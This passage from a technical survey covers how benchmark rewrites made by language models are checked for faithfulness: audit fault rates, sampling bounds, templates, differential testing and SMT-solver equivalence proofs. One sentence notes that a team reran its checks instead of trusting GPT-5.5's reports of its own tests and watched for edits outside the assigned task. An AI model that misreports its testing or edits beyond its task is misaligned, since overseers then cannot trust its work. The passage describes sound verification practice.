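The reviewers worked independently, with instructions to give a 0 when in doubt. By majority vote, 20 statements (4.2%) scored 0, 147 scored 1 and 313 scored 2. Of the 20 unfaithful statements, 12 came from NP-complete problems and 8 from easier related problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fleiss' kappa was 0.79 overall and 0.85 for the score of 0, so the reviewers agreed more on which statements were unfaithful than on how heavily the others were disguised.

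The team removed the 20 unfaithful statements, but nobody reviewed about 1,650 of the 2,114 statements in the finished benchmark in this way. At the same rate, nearly 70 of those would be unfaithful. The search may have raised the rate. A rewrite that changes the problem usually makes the panel fail, because the panel's programs are run on the original problem's tests. Unlike simple paraphrasing, the search therefore favours such rewrites when they get past the checks.

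### Faults left after automatic screening

Zhang and colleagues, whose four conditions define a legal rewrite, audited a wider range of rewrites. They sampled 240, 80 from each of their three kinds, that had already passed rule-based screening and a review by GPT-4o. Two annotators labelled each one legal or illegal and agreed on 95.0% of them (kappa 0.72).

The published results don't include a fault rate, but one can be calculated from the agreement figures using the formula for kappa. Agreement of 95.0% means that the annotators disagreed on 12 rewrites. For kappa to be 0.72 with 12 disagreements, they must both have labelled the same 18 rewrites illegal. So 7.5% of the screened rewrites were judged faulty by both annotators, and 12.5% by at least one.

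The same calculation works for each kind of rewrite. For Concept Reduction, which removes incidental detail, agreement was 91.2% and kappa only 0.34. Only one set of whole numbers fits these figures: one annotator labelled nine rewrites illegal, and the other labelled only two, both among those nine. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of illegal labels, but the annotators evidently disagreed about which details a rewriter may leave out.

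For Typed Reformulation, which recasts the task as another kind of reasoning, the two reviewers agreed much better (93.8%, with a kappa of 0.82), but they also agreed on more faults. Both must have labelled 15 or 16 of the 80 rewrites illegal, nearly a fifth. Rewrites that changed the problem could explain a good part of the 24.6-point drop that Typed Reformulation caused on search problems, though probably less than half. Models solved 56% of the originals on average, so if a fifth of the rewrites changed the problem and models failed all of them, accuracy would fall by about 11 points for that reason alone.

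Singh and colleagues set their rewriters a harder task than paraphrasing. Starting from 100 GSM8K problems, several models changed the facts of each story while keeping the calculation and the answer, so that a plague infecting people might become a rumour spreading among them. They produced 1,000 rewrites. GPT-4o then judged whether the old answer still looked correct for each new question, and this stage removed 20% of them. After further filters for near-duplicates and easy problems, people reviewed a set of 518 and rejected 20, or 3.9%. All 20 failed on quality, meaning that the numbers or the answer no longer matched, and three of them were also incoherent. (The main text of the paper gives a slightly different account, with two annotators per rewrite and fewer than 3% rejected.)

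The rate of faulty rewrites depends strongly on when it is measured. Before filtering, about 23% of the 1,000 rewrites were faulty if GPT-4o was right about every one it removed, or about 3% if it was wrong about all of them. The review took place after this filter, so its results can't be used to determine where the true rate falls in that range.

Reviewers can catch errors in a rewrite that scoring can miss. One original problem mixes a grape drink with a peach drink that is four-sixths water, and 14 litres of water remain after a spill. The rejected rewrite makes the peach drink 60% water, which changes the correct answer to 13.4 litres. Singh and colleagues report that a model still answered 14 litres, possibly from memory, so the rewrite looked successful when the model's answer was marked against the original key.

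For comparison, the team also made 500 ordinary paraphrases of the same 100 problems. They read the paraphrases and found that 14 (2.8%) had changed the problem or the calculation needed to solve it.

### Wrong answer keys

The largest rates measured on hundreds of rewrites come from Zhou and colleagues, who compared their own method, RePro, with three earlier ones. Auto-Dataset writes new questions similar to an existing one. ITD is the method of Zhu and colleagues, which changes the story and keeps the numbers and steps. VarBench turns a problem into a template, draws new numbers and computes the new answer with a program. Zhou and colleagues counted how many of the resulting problems had a correct reference answer:

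| Method | Correct key, GSM8K | Correct key, MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Dataset | 87.10% | 79.99% |
| ITD | 89.11% | 81.15% |
| VarBench | 95.14% | 87.36% |

For Auto-Dataset and ITD, the share of correct answer keys fell from around 90% on the two easiest levels of MATH to between 75% and 80% on the two hardest.

These errors are in the answer key, not in the rewritten problem. VarBench changes the numbers on purpose, so a faulty program can attach a wrong answer to a good question. The rewrite that keeps Ann off the ends, by contrast, changes the problem but has a correct key. The two kinds of error are hardest to tell apart for ITD, which is meant to keep the numbers and steps and therefore the answer. If the old key doesn't fit the rewritten problem, either the rewriter changed something that matters or the key was wrong from the start.

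Zhou and colleagues also judged whether each problem was clear and whether it was feasible, meaning that it had a realistic solution. On GSM8K, every ITD rewrite was clear and 99.19% were feasible, but only 89.11% had a correct answer key. About one in ten was therefore clear and solvable but had the wrong answer. A reviewer who read only the rewrite and checked whether it made sense would pass nearly all of these.

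The team made these judgments with proof software and language models, and had people review doubtful cases. To test the judgments, human auditors checked 2,400 problems, 600 from each of four methods, including RePro. Each set of 600 had 100 problems from GSM8K and 100 from each of the five levels of MATH. The auditors saw the original, the rewrite and the reference answer, but not the software's results. They agreed with the software on every criterion for every problem.

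That supports the rates, but such complete agreement is surprising. Annotators in the other studies disagreed with one another on 2% to 9% of items, and some of the criteria here, such as whether a situation is realistic, are partly matters of opinion. Zhou and colleagues report how often people agreed with the software but not how often they agreed with one another, so it is hard to tell how they handled borderline cases.

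The rates also seem to vary between batches of rewrites. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the problems that RePro had managed to rewrite, Auto-Dataset's share of correct keys on GSM8K fell from 87.10% to 80.65%. RePro had succeeded on 88% of the problems, and leaving out the rest could not have lowered the share below 85.4%. The 80.65% must therefore come from a different batch, so a difference of a few points between two methods may not mean much.

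### The rates side by side

Thomas and Thomas read 40 groups of problems from MathCheck, a published benchmark whose paraphrases were written by GPT-4-Turbo and had passed a check for plausible language. They found faults in four groups. In the clearest case, the original problem has Alex weighing 2 less than 4 times Grace's weight of 125, which gives 498. The paraphrase uses repeated doublings ("twice the doubled weight"), and its natural reading gives 998. Another of the four is debatable because it changes "four times as old as" to "four times more than", which strictly means five times but which many people use to mean four. A vote among models, run on all 129 groups, flagged four groups, none of which Thomas and Thomas had found faulty.

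*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of 400 paraphrases. A program compared the numbers in each paraphrase with those in the original and found 13 that differed. All 13 were equivalent, such as "10 years" for "a decade". The audit also found six paraphrases that stopped mid-sentence. The paper concludes that changes of meaning are rare, but comparing numbers can support this only for errors that involve numbers. For example, the program would not detect a paraphrase that dropped the rule that Ann and Ben may not sit together.

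| Rewrites | What was counted | Rate | Before or after filtering | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (Sayeedi and colleagues) | Statement unfaithful to the original | 20 of 480 (4.2%) | After tests and a model's review | Three students, by majority |
| Mathematics, logic and code (Zhang and colleagues) | Rewrite illegal according to both annotators | 18 of 240 (7.5%), inferred from kappa | After rules and a model's review | Two annotators |
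| GSM8K with new facts (Singh and colleagues) | Numbers or answer no longer match, or story incoherent | 20 of 518 (3.9%) | After a model's review | Three annotators, by majority |
| GSM8K paraphrases (Singh and colleagues) | Problem or calculation changed | 14 of 500 (2.8%) | Before | The team, by reading |
| Theorems with a new connecting phrase (Thomas and Thomas) | Statement logically wrong | 7 of 15 (47%) | After a fluency check | Two annotators |
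| MathCheck paraphrases (Thomas and Thomas) | Question changed or ambiguous | 4 of 40 (10%) | After a plausibility check | The authors, by reading |
| Paraphrases from four test sets (*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*) | Text cut off in mid-sentence | 6 of 400 (1.5%) | Before | The authors, with a program |
| Auto-Dataset (Zhou and colleagues) | Wrong answer key | 12.9% on GSM8K, 20.0% on MATH | Before | Proof software and models, with people for doubtful cases |
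| ITD (Zhou and colleagues) | Wrong answer key | 10.9% on GSM8K, 18.9% on MATH | Before | The same |
| VarBench (Zhou and colleagues) | Wrong answer key | 4.9% on GSM8K, 12.6% on MATH | After the method's own checks | The same |

Averaging all the rows would be a mistake, because the last three measure a different fault and the others aren't comparable with each other either. A rate measured after filtering depends on both the rewriter and the filter. The 3.9% for GSM8K with new facts, for instance, would have been higher with the same rewriters and a weaker filter. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Paraphrasing a short word problem is easier than disguising a scheduling problem over several hundred words, and both are easier than replacing "if and only if" without changing the logic.

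The error rate within one study can depend heavily on which rewrites are counted. Thomas and Thomas reviewed 15 rewritten theorems of one type because models kept failing on that type, and seven (47%) were faulty. In the whole first version of their test, they identified 11 faulty rewrites among 366 items, or 3%. The higher rate covers only the worst type of rewrite, while the lower one covers every type, including some that nobody read in full.

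An evaluator has to sample a new set of rewrites to know its fault rate, but published rates suggest what to expect. After models have screened the rewrites, a careful reader still finds faults in roughly 4% to 8% of them, and in more when the rewriter had to change the form of the task.

### How much a clean sample rules out

Sometimes reviewers find no faults at all, as Zhou and colleagues' auditors did for RePro's 600 problems, whose answers all had machine-checked proofs. The true rate may still be above zero. If a share *p* of all the rewrites is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no faults is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

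*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if reviewers find no faults in n rewrites, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This limit is 0.5% for RePro's 600 problems and 3% for any one level of MATH, which has 100 problems in the sample. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of rewrites are faulty, a team needs to check about 300 and find no faults.

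Small samples leave the true fault rate very uncertain. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) checked 20 paraphrases in each language of a multiple-choice test. Even if all 20 had been perfect, the rate could have been as high as 14%. Thomas and Thomas's review found seven faults in 15, which is compatible with a true rate of about 25% to 70%. For the 20 unfaithful statements among 480 programming problems, the range is about 2.7% to 6.3%. This range is somewhat too narrow, because many of those statements are successive versions of one another and may share a fault.

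The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every fault in the sample. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*.

### What reviewers miss

Reviewers overlook some faults, and the overlap between two independent reviewers' findings can be used to estimate how many. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations from two catches. If one reviewer finds *a* faults, the other finds *b*, and *m* of these are found by both, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. The figures from Zhang and colleagues' audit are consistent with two annotators who found about 24 faults each, 18 of them in common. The estimate is 24 × 24 / 18 = 32 faults, two more than the 30 rewrites that at least one annotator flagged. The method assumes that every flag is right and that the annotators' oversights are unrelated. The second assumption is doubtful because a subtly weakened condition is hard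 for everyone to see, so the real number of missed faults may well be larger.

Reviewers who read the original first, as Sayeedi and colleagues' reviewers did, may overlook a condition missing from the rewrite. For example, someone who has just read that Ann and Ben may not sit together can easily assume the rule still applies in a rewrite that omits it. A team could guard against this by having some reviewers solve the rewrite before they see the original.

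Reviewers differ widely in strictness. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, one annotator found a change of meaning in 4.7% of claims and another in 32.7%. The annotators did not all read the same claims, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. Reviewers can also disagree about how much a particular change matters. One question in the multiple-choice test asks which two terms describe weather, and a paraphrase turned the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" into a description of how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows. Both annotators accepted the paraphrase as correct but noted that the question asks for two terms.

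Reviewers' expertise also limits what they can check. Comparing two statements of a school word problem takes no special training, but some of the programming problems involve routing several goods through one network in whole units, and the existence of a fast solution depends on a single word. Sayeedi and colleagues' rewriter was also allowed to add true conditions that never affect the answer. Recognizing that such a condition is harmless may take a short proof, but reviewers were told not to solve the problem.

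Human review is also slow. The review of 480 programming problems required 1,440 separate readings of statements that average 378 words, plus the originals. At five minutes each, that is 120 hours of work for less than a quarter of the benchmark. At one minute each, the 265,000 paraphrases that Lunardi and colleagues generated would take one person more than two working years, with nobody checking the verdicts. For sets of that size, people can estimate the fault rate from a sample but cannot remove all the faults.

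Comparing a rewrite with its original cannot reveal a fault that the original already has. Singh and colleagues found such faults in GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K problems with new names and numbers. One problem asks what a man earns by selling the six cod he caught, but gives the weights of only the first, the second and the last, so it cannot be solved. A faithful rewrite would also be unsolvable. Wrong answer keys carry over in the same way, and they are common in some difficult tests. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, which found more than 92% of the questions valid but only 59.6% of the answers. It therefore makes sense to check the originals before rewriting them. Sayeedi and colleagues did this, with two authors independently checking every reference answer.

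Occasionally a rewrite fixes a flaw in the original problem. One GSM8K problem gives a man's hourly wage and weekly bonus and asks what he earned in April, without saying how many weeks to count. A rewrite by Singh and colleagues' models states that the month has four weeks. The answer key was computed for four weeks, so it fits the rewrite better than the original. A strict reviewer could still fairly reject the rewrite for adding an assumption.

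## Rewriting by fixed rules and testing by execution

Human review is too slow for large sets of rewrites, so many teams limit what the rewriter may change or check its work by running programs. A computer can compare two programs on thousands of inputs in the time a reviewer needs for one problem. These methods reliably catch some faults but completely miss others, mostly because the programs work on formulas and numbers, while the model under test is given the problem as text.

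### Renaming

The safest rewrite only renames the variables. If no two variables end up with the same name, each equation keeps its form and each solution carries over under the new names. Böhler and colleagues call this relation isomorphism.

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, renamed the variables in all 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, between 1938 and 2024. They call the resulting test PutnamGAP. (It also contains a more ambitious kind of rewrite, which needs model judges.) One of the problems asks for the best proportions of a buoy with volume *V* = (5/3)π*r*²*h* and a fixed surface area. It appears under four sets of new names:

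| Family | *V* | *r* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | volume | radius | altitude |
| Unrelated words | calendar | monument | daybreak |
| Misleading | surfacearea | perimeterlength | depthvalue |
| Garbled | mnbvcxza | qzxwvtnp | yrklsfhd |

OpenAI's o3, a language model, proposes a new name for each variable, given the variable's role and context. An ordinary program then rejects any name the problem already uses, and constants such as π stay as they are. The whole set took about 15 minutes to process. Hao and colleagues use no judge at this stage because they regard every accepted version as equivalent by construction.

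The collision check is needed because giving two variables the same name forces them to be equal. If the buoy's radius were also called *h*, it would have to equal the height, the volume would become (5/3)π*h*³, and there would be no proportions left to choose. A safe check also compares the new names with one another, so that two variables don't receive the same one. The replacement must change every occurrence of a variable and nothing else. For example, renaming a variable *a* must not change the article in "a cone".

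The guarantee covers the equations but not the English around them. In the misleading family, the buoy's volume is called "surfacearea" in a problem that also fixes the real surface area. A solver who tracks the definitions gets the same answer, but the text is harder to read. Across 18 models, descriptive names left accuracy almost unchanged, while the other three families lowered it slightly, perhaps partly because the prose was confusing.

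Renaming can also change a problem when a name has its own meaning. In *TraceViT*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this problem with ARC, a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. To get more varied training data, the team swapped colours consistently throughout a puzzle, a one-to-one renaming. But some rules give one colour a special role, such as grey for a line that acts as an axis, and recolouring those grids breaks the rule that the official examples establish.

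Liu and colleagues ruled out recolouring in 80 of 500 tasks and protected at least one colour in another 324. They could not automate these decisions, so people made them task by task. Protecting every colour mentioned in a task's program blocked harmless swaps, while checking only that the recoloured grids were consistent with one another let broken puzzles through.

### Templates and solution functions

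Renaming leaves the answer unchanged, so a model that has memorized the answer can still give it. To prevent this, an evaluator can turn the problem into a template with a solution function. The seating problem becomes "*n* people sit in a row, and Ann and Ben may not sit together", with the solution function *n*! − 2(*n* − 1)!. Each new value of *n* then produces a new question and its answer. For *n* = 6, the answer is 720 − 240 = 480.

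In *VarBench*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024) built such templates from GSM8K. A language model replaced the numbers in each question with placeholders and wrote the solution function. Experts checked that the function's inputs matched the extracted numbers, that the numbers matched the placeholders, and that the function returned the known answer for the original values. The model then proposed a range for each number, and crowd workers reviewed the ranges.

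People had to correct about 60% of the ranges, including one that allowed a fractional number of bolts, and 15% of the solution functions. The errors in the functions are more worrying because those functions had already reproduced the original answers. For example, a seating function that returned 3 × (*n* − 1)! would give the correct 72 for five people, but 360 instead of 480 for six, because the 3 should have been *n* − 2. Reviewers also found seven GSM8K problems with wrong published answers.

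On the new numbers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 62.1%. Qian and colleagues take drops like this as evidence that models had trained on GSM8K, but the new numbers also made the arithmetic harder. In one original problem, two $30 shirts cost $36 after a 40% discount. In a resampled version, 52 shirts at $13 each cost $277.16 after a 59% discount. Llama 3 chose the right steps but miscalculated 59% of 676.

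A method from June 2026 is meant to work without the human corrections. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* with a GSM8K problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, for a total of 72. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, first writes the solution as *a* + *a*/*d*, with *a* = 48 and *d* = 2, and software confirms that this gives 72. The model then lists which quantities may change and under what conditions, such as *a* being a whole number. It generates the new values *a* = 30 and *d* = 5, and the formula gives the new key, 36.

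The model lists the exact phrases to replace, and ordinary code makes the replacements, so the rest of the question cannot change. For example, "48 of her friends" becomes "30 of her friends", and "half as many" becomes "a fifth as many". Inserting the raw number instead, as in "she sold 5 clips in May", would change the answer to 35.

Much of the trouble comes from quantities that a problem mentions more than once. One problem describes chairs with "a capacity of two people each" and later says that the rest "each had two people". If the edit changes only the first mention, the question no longer matches its answer key. A final audit therefore discards questions that still contain old phrases, lack the new numbers or look garbled. Only 732 of 1,885 GSM8K problems (39%) passed all the checks, compared with 94% and 96% of the problems in two collections with shorter, more regular texts. Barker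 and colleagues attribute the difference to GSM8K's longer and more varied language.

They did not check all the surviving questions by hand, and they acknowledge that subtle errors may remain. GPT-OSS-120B's answers matched the key on 643 of the 732 new GSM8K problems. The other 89 mismatches come from some mixture of the model's mistakes and faulty rewrites, so at most roughly 12% of the keys are wrong, unless the model sometimes matched a wrong key. This could happen because the same model wrote the formulas behind the keys and could misread a problem the same way twice.

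The paper's largest figure, a 26-point drop for the model Gemma4, probably overstates the effect of changing the numbers. The drops are measured from 100% because the test contains only problems that GPT-OSS-120B had solved in their original form. But Gemma4 had solved only 81% of the original GSM8K problems, so it probably failed some of the test problems in their original form.

### How templates fail

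Zhou and colleagues examined faulty candidates from their own implementation of VarBench. Some solution functions crash, for example because they use an undefined variable, and running them reveals the fault. Others run normally but return a wrong number. Comparing the result with the known answer can catch these for the original values, but new values have no known answer. In the remaining cases, the problem itself makes no sense, such as one about an eight-day week, but the function still computes an answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that VarBench's later checks would remove some of these candidates.

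In their counts, VarBench had the most correct keys of the three earlier methods, but it also produced the most problems without a realistic solution. Its rates were 3.2% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, compared with 0.8% and 2.2% for ITD, which keeps the original numbers.

Giving each number a sensible range does not prevent impossible problems, because the numbers must also be consistent with each other. In one of Barker and colleagues' examples, Vanessa picks 17 carrots, her mother picks 14, and 24 of the carrots are good, which leaves 7 bad ones. Forty is a reasonable number of carrots, but if 40 were good, the formula would give −9 bad ones. The seating function also gives an impossible answer for a row of one person, because 1! − 2 × 0! = −1.

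Wider ranges can also exceed what a program was written to handle. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the grids in some ARC puzzles, a program could have more diagonals or blocks than its code had room for. It would then omit some without raising an error and produce a grid that looked normal but broke the rule. No check on the grid's form could detect this, so the team required explicit limits in the code.

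### Running the old and new programs side by side

If the original and the rewrite both exist as programs, a checker can run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Programmers call this differential testing. Liu and colleagues used it on a large scale. To train a model on the intermediate steps of ARC solutions, they had GPT-5.5 rewrite existing puzzle programs to build each output one step at a time without changing the final outputs.

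Each rewritten program had to pass six automatic gates:

- It had to reproduce existing data. For one collection, this meant recomputing all 1,000 released pairs of grids for each of 400 tasks, and the 400,000 pairs showed no mismatches or errors. Programs from a second collection had to reproduce the official examples cell by cell.
- The old and new programs had to behave identically for hundreds of random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The comparison covered outputs, errors and rejected inputs.
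- Every grid had to be rectangular, with at most 30 rows and columns and only the ten permitted colours. The last step had to equal the output.
- An unusual number of steps triggered a review.
- So did outputs that never changed, outputs identical to their inputs, and identical inputs with different outputs.
- The team ran every gate again and did not rely on GPT-5.5's reports of its own tests. It also compared fingerprints of the code between batches, to detect edits outside the assigned task and changes that had silently disappeared.

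Comparing errors and rejected inputs catches faults that comparing outputs alone would miss. A puzzle generator draws random values and discards those that would make an invalid puzzle. If a rewritten generator discards different values, each puzzle it produces may still be correct while the mix of puzzles changes. In the seating example, a correct program rejects a row of one person, since Ann and Ben cannot both be in it. A rewrite that returns −1 instead gives the same results as the original on every valid row and differs only on this one.

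The gates could not check whether the intermediate steps made sense as a solution. People reviewed pictures of the steps and asked for roughly a dozen fixes per batch of 50 tasks, even though the programs had passed every gate.

### Trying every seating

For small problems, a checker doesn't need to sample inputs because it can try them all. For the seating problem and the rewrite that keeps Ann off the ends, a short program can list every order of the row and count those that obey each rule:

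| People in the row | Ann and Ben apart | Ann not at an end | Allowed by both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 72 | 72 | 36 |
| 6 | 480 | 480 | 288 |
| 7 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 2,400 |

The two totals are always equal, but a checker that compares individual seatings in alphabetical order finds the fault on the seventh. The first six seatings of five people begin with Ann and Ben side by side, which both rules forbid. The seventh is Ann, Carl, Ben, Dana, Eve, which the original rule allows and the rewritten rule forbids.

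Small cases are also best for finding this fault. With *n* people, the rewrite rules out 2/(*n* − 1) of the original's seatings, which is all of them for three people, half for five and only 2% for 101.

Comparing seatings takes a little more preparation than comparing totals. The solution function has to list the solutions, or at least test a proposed one, while most benchmarks store only the final number. If the rewrite has a new story, the checker also needs a mapping from its runners to the original people. This mapping should be fixed before the comparison starts, because a checker that can search for any renaming will accept the end-seat rewrite for three people, as shown earlier.

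### Checks that run in one direction

When there are too many solutions to list, a checker can test whether a solution of the rewritten problem satisfies the original, as Michailidis and colleagues do. This doesn't check whether every solution of the original remains a solution of the rewritten problem.

The seating rewrites show what each direction can detect:

| Rewrite | New solutions that satisfy the original | Original solutions that survive |
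|---|---|---|
| Five runners, two of whom must stand apart | 72 of 72 | 72 of 72 |
| Carl must also sit in the middle | 16 of 16 | 16 of 72 |
| No rule about Ann and Ben | 72 of 120 | 72 of 72 |
| Only Ann directly to the left of Ben forbidden | 72 of 96 | 72 of 72 |
| Ann not at an end | 36 of 72 | 36 of 72 |

Checking the rewrite's solutions against the original problem cannot detect the extra rule about Carl, however many solutions are checked. It can detect a dropped rule, but checking one solution may not be enough. If the rewrite omits the rule about Ann and Ben, a random solution to the rewrite still satisfies the original 60% of the time. Checking the original's solutions against the rewrite detects the extra rule quickly, because 56 of the 72 original seatings break that rule. Three seatings chosen at random from the 72 would all satisfy it only about 1% of the time.

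The fastest rewrite that Michailidis and colleagues found has this weakness. The problem is to construct a covering array, a table useful for planning software tests. Each cell holds one of *g* values, and in any *t* rows, every combination of *t* values must appear in some column. Although the prompt told the rewriter, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to preserve the meaning exactly, the constraint model it produced requires the first *g*ᵗ columns to list the combinations in increasing order. The new model solved the test instances about 250 times faster than the original, and the original model accepted every answer. But the new model rules out equally valid covering arrays whose columns are in another order.

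Michailidis and colleagues acknowledge that the new model restricts the solutions, which is harmless if the user needs only one valid table. But the published code may rule out every solution in some cases, because it appears to impose the increasing order on every choice of *t* rows at once. If *t* is 2 and the cells hold 0 or 1, the upper row of each pair must begin 0101 and the lower row 0011. With three rows, the middle row is the lower row of one pair and the upper row of another, so it would have to begin both ways. The new model therefore has no solution, although the original accepts the rows 0011, 0101 and 0110. None of the reported tests failed in this way, so the test instances presumably included no such case.

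### What passing the tests establishes

Agreement between two programs is conclusive only for the inputs tested, but sometimes no other inputs will be used. The 400,000 recomputed ARC pairs are the entire released collection, so anyone who uses only those pairs does not need to check the outputs further.

If 1,000 random inputs for a task show no mismatch, the rule of three implies that the programs probably differ on fewer than 0.3% of the inputs that the same generator would produce. With 300 seeds, the limit is 1%. Neither figure applies to inputs that the generator never produces or produces only under other settings.

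Faults can also appear just beyond the largest case tested. Suppose a rewrite of the seating problem adds that at most six people may sit between Ann and Ben. In rows of up to eight people, there are never more than six others, so a checker could try every seating, more than 46,000 in all, without finding a difference. With nine people, the rule removes 10,080 of the 282,240 allowed seatings. Ruling out such faults for every row length takes a proof over all inputs.

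Even a perfect comparison of programs shows that two problems have the same solutions only if each program matches its problem's text. Suppose a rewriter overlooks the rule about Ann and Ben, then writes both the program and its tests. The tests will list 24 seatings for four people and 120 for five, and the program will return those numbers. More tests won't help, because their expected answers will come from the same misreading. Liu and colleagues avoided this by taking their expected outputs from the old programs and existing data, not from GPT-5.5.

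A word problem usually has no existing program to supply the expected outputs, so someone has to write one from the original text and another from the rewrite. If the same person or model writes both after reading both texts, the rule about Ann and Ben can easily end up in the second program even though the rewrite never mentions it. The two programs will then agree on every seating, and the faulty rewrite will pass. It is safer if someone who has seen only the rewrite writes the second program.

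## Proving equivalence with a constraint solver

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas with arithmetic can be satisfied, can compare two problems on every possible input, while test runs cover only the inputs someone chose. The checker first maps the variables of one problem to those of the other, then uses the solver to search for values that satisfy one problem but not the other. If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample that shows where the problems differ. If it proves that none exist, the problems have the same solutions under that mapping.

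For the seating problem, let *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* be the seats of the five people, all different whole numbers from 1 to 5. The original rule is *a* − *b* ≠ 1 and *b* − *a* ≠ 1. The rewrite that keeps Ann off the ends requires *a* ≠ 1 and *a* ≠ 5. The checker has the solver search for seats that obey exactly one of these rules, and the solver can return *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, with the others in the remaining seats. If the rewrite instead requires at least one person between Ann and Ben, so that |*a* − *b*| ≥ 2, the solver finds no counterexample, because different whole numbers that don't differ by 1 must differ by at least 2.

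*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), which compares formulas outside optimization, uses the solver Z3 to test whether ¬(φ = ψ) can be satisfied. Every query finished in under a second. Astorga, Liu and colleagues had used the same idea in *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs* (2024) to remove duplicates, such as 2*x* + 3*y* and 3*y* + 2*x*, from a search for good models. When the solver couldn't decide, they treated the two versions as distinct. A checker of rewrites should be just as cautious, since an undecided query doesn't prove that the two versions are equivalent.

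A solver can rule out infinitely many values because it works with the constraints instead of trying each value. In the workshop problem, *x* desks and *y* bookshelves may total at most 100. Suppose a rewriter adds a limit of 100 desks. A counterexample would need *x* > 100, but adding *x* + *y* ≤ 100 to −*y* ≤ 0 gives *x* ≤ 100, so the new limit excludes no solutions. Over the real numbers, if a set of linear constraints has a solution, every linear inequality that follows from the constraints can be derived by adding multiples of them in this way. *ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) stores the multipliers as exact fractions so that a separate program can recheck the proof. Whole-number variables take more work because some conditions hold for whole numbers but fail for the fractions between them.

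### The two questions SOVER asks

In an optimization problem, the constraints determine which plans are allowed and the objective ranks them. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's system SOVER checks both parts. It takes two problems, *A* and *B*, written as code for an optimization program, and works in three steps.

First, a language model (GPT-5.4-mini in the experiments) proposes a mapping between the variables, and another between parameters such as costs and capacities. The model then gets a second prompt to correct the mapping. Ordinary code substitutes the mapping into *B*, so that both problems use the same list of variables **x**. Below, *C*(**x**) means that **x** meets all the constraints, *O*(**x**) is the objective, and a subscript shows which problem each belongs to.

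Second, Z3 looks for a plan that only one of the problems allows. If there is none, then

∀**x**: *C*_A(**x**) ↔ *C*_B(**x**)

Third, Z3 looks for two allowed plans, **x** and **y**, that the problems rank differently. If there are none, then

∀**x**, **y**: *C*_A(**x**) ∧ *C*_A(**y**) → [*O*_A(**x**) ≤ *O*_A(**y**) ↔ *O*_B(**x**) ≤ *O*_B(**y**)]

Each query has ten seconds. If Z3 can't decide in time, the pair has no proof in either direction.

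Together the two formulas imply that *A* and *B* have the same best solutions. If a plan **x*** has the lowest cost in *A*, then *O*_A(**x***) ≤ *O*_A(**y**) for every plan **y** that *A* allows. The second formula implies that *O*_B(**x***) ≤ *O*_B(**y**) for the same plans, and the first implies that these are exactly the plans that *B* allows. So **x*** also has the lowest cost in *B*. The same argument works starting from *B*. For a maximization problem, the inequalities are reversed.

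The argument needs both formulas. Without the first, *B* might forbid **x*** or allow a better plan. Without the second, *B* might allow the same plans but have a different optimum.

### Desks, bookshelves and cents

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's workshop problem is to maximize 50*x* + 30*y*, subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 100, *y* ≤ 70, and *x*, *y* ≥ 0. The second version drops *y* ≤ 70, but the best plan is still 100 desks.

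SOVER's first query finds the error. The rewrite omits the limit of 70 bookshelves but still allows every plan that the original allows, so any counterexample must have more than 70 bookshelves, such as a plan with no desks and 71 bookshelves. If only whole items count, the original forbids 465 of the 5,151 plans that the rewrite allows. The counterexample also identifies *y* ≤ 70 as the missing condition, because it breaks no other condition.

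The supplier example, with prices of $4 and $6 a unit, goes the other way, because changing dollars to cents changes the minimum cost but not the best plan. The constraints are identical, so the first query finds nothing. For the second query, Z3 would need two plans with 4*x* + 6*y* ≤ 4*x*′ + 6*y*′ and 400*x* + 600*y* > 400*x*′ + 600*y*′. Dividing the second inequality by 100 contradicts the first, so SOVER accepts the change of units. (A test question that asks for the minimum cost would still need a new answer key.)

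The ranking test is stricter than some evaluators need. Suppose a rewrite of the workshop problem keeps the limit but lowers the price of a desk from $50 to $40. The best plan is still 100 desks. But in the original, 45 desks ($2,250) rank above 70 bookshelves ($2,100), while in the rewrite the desks bring in only $1,800 and rank below the bookshelves. SOVER would reject this rewrite, even though an answer key of "100 desks" remains correct.

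### Comparing text, graphs or one solved case

Comparing the two models as text, the simplest alternative, fails on trivial changes such as rewriting *x* + *y* ≤ 100 as 100 ≥ *y* + *x*, which is the same constraint.

*ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares graphs instead. Each variable and each constraint becomes a point, and a line joins a variable to every constraint it appears in, labelled with the variable's coefficient. Two models match if relabelling the points turns one graph into the other, so the order and names of the variables don't matter. But the added rule of at most 100 desks would create another point, and the models would no longer match. Wang and colleagues accept this strictness, and count a model with extra helper variables as different because it no longer follows the problem's text directly. Zhu and Xu compared models written by three language models with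 reference models, and found 51 pairs that their version of the graph test rejected even though both models provably allowed the same plans.
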